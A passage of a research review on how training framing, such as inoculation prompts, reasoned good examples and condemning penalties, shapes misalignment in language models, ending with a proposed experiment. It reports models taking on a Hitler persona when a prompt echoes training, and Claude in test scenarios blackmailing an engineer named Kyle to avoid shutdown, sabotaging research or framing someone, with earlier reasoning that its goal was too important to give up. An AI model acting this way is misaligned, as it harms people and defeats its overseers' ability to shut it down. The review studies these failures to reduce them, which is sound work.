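In another experiment, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without an instruction, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, while inoculated models almost never did. With the original instruction, the inoculated models gave that name nearly every time, and they often gave it even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

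So the changed framing seems to have made the models misbehave less, but also taught them when to misbehave. That makes some sense, because an inoculating instruction permits or requests the conduct in one setting, without any blame or any reason why it would be wrong in another.

Some changes to the training answers made misaligned answers less common. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When they repeated this instruction in tests on unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on another model's answers without reasoning, and 3.1% when the training answers included that model's reasoning, which typically explained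 that the user wanted a wrong answer.

The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what a penalty would do. They report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning. The models in that training learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there. However, Anthropic measured the reduction without repeating the inoculating instruction, and conditional misalignment may appear only when something in a prompt resembles that instruction.

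### Good examples with and without reasons

Anthropic has also tested whether reasons help a model learn to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used invented scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically. In one, a man named Kyle is about to shut the model down, and the model has information that he is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept the shutdown. The other two scenarios tempt it to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average across the three.

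The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples by telling the assistant to think carefully about ethics and rules, and deleted that instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new ones it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

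A different set of examples worked equally well with far less text. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. The assistant was never tempted, so the examples were quite unlike the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

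These results suggest that a model learns more from examples that explain good conduct than from examples that only show it, but the examples also differed in other ways. The instruction behind the best set also told the assistant to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without this step the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. A stricter test would keep the decisions and answer lengths the same and change only the reasons, for example by replacing ethical reasons with warnings about getting caught.

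The written reasoning did change in the way critics of reward training would want. Before training, models that chose blackmail often wrote that their goal was too important to give up. After training on the advice examples, a model considered blackmailing Kyle and rejected it as manipulative, without estimating its chances of success. If the text reflects how the model decides, Baum and colleagues would call this treating the norm as a constraint, but a model can learn to write such an explanation without being guided by it.

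Most of this training was supervised fine-tuning, so it involved no penalties. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on good examples and on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. They don't claim these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged it. A developer who explains honesty in one stage of training but rewards unnoticed cheating in the next is still teaching the model to cheat.

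### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared models trained with penalties that condemn to models trained with neutral penalties of equal size. Okamoto and colleagues changed the prompts given to already trained models, the inoculation studies changed the framing of bad examples, and Kutasov and colleagues changed the explanations in good examples.

A model never reads its reward, so the experiment would need another way to convey condemnation to it. In each training session, the email agent from the earlier example could negotiate several deals, some of which it could close only by disclosing a colleague's private message. Whenever the scorer detected a disclosure, the agent would lose 50 points and read a message about the disclosure before starting the next deal. Copies of the same model would be split into four groups that differed only in the message they read after a disclosure.

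| Group | What the message conveys |
|---|---|
| Bare penalty | The agent has lost 50 points for the disclosure |
| Price | Disclosure costs 50 points, and the agent may disclose whenever it pays |
| Harm | The agent has lost 50 points, and the disclosure damaged the colleague's career |
| Condemnation | The same as for harm, and the agent was wrong to betray her trust and is to blame |

After training, the researchers would remove the messages and offer deals worth much more than 50 points, including some where the agent had good reason to think nobody would notice a disclosure. If training teaches agents only to weigh the penalty against the gain, the four groups should disclose about equally often. If the condemned agents kept more secrets than those that had read about the harm, blame would have had an effect beyond that of the facts about harm. If those two groups kept equally many secrets,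 and both kept more than the group given only the penalty, the facts about harm would be enough to explain the improvement. The experiment by Kurz and colleagues with the £2 fine couldn't separate these possibilities.

The groups would soon behave differently, and an agent that disclosed less would also receive fewer penalties. To keep the total penalties equal, the researchers could run a second version in which every group learns from the same recorded sessions and only the messages differ. They should also test other norms, such as not altering an invoice, to see whether the agents learned anything general. They should repeat the tests with phrases from the training messages, since Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can behave well until something in the prompt resembles its training.

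Each group would need more than one trained model. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the same data and settings, one harmless instruction brought out the persona 90% of the time in some models and never in others.
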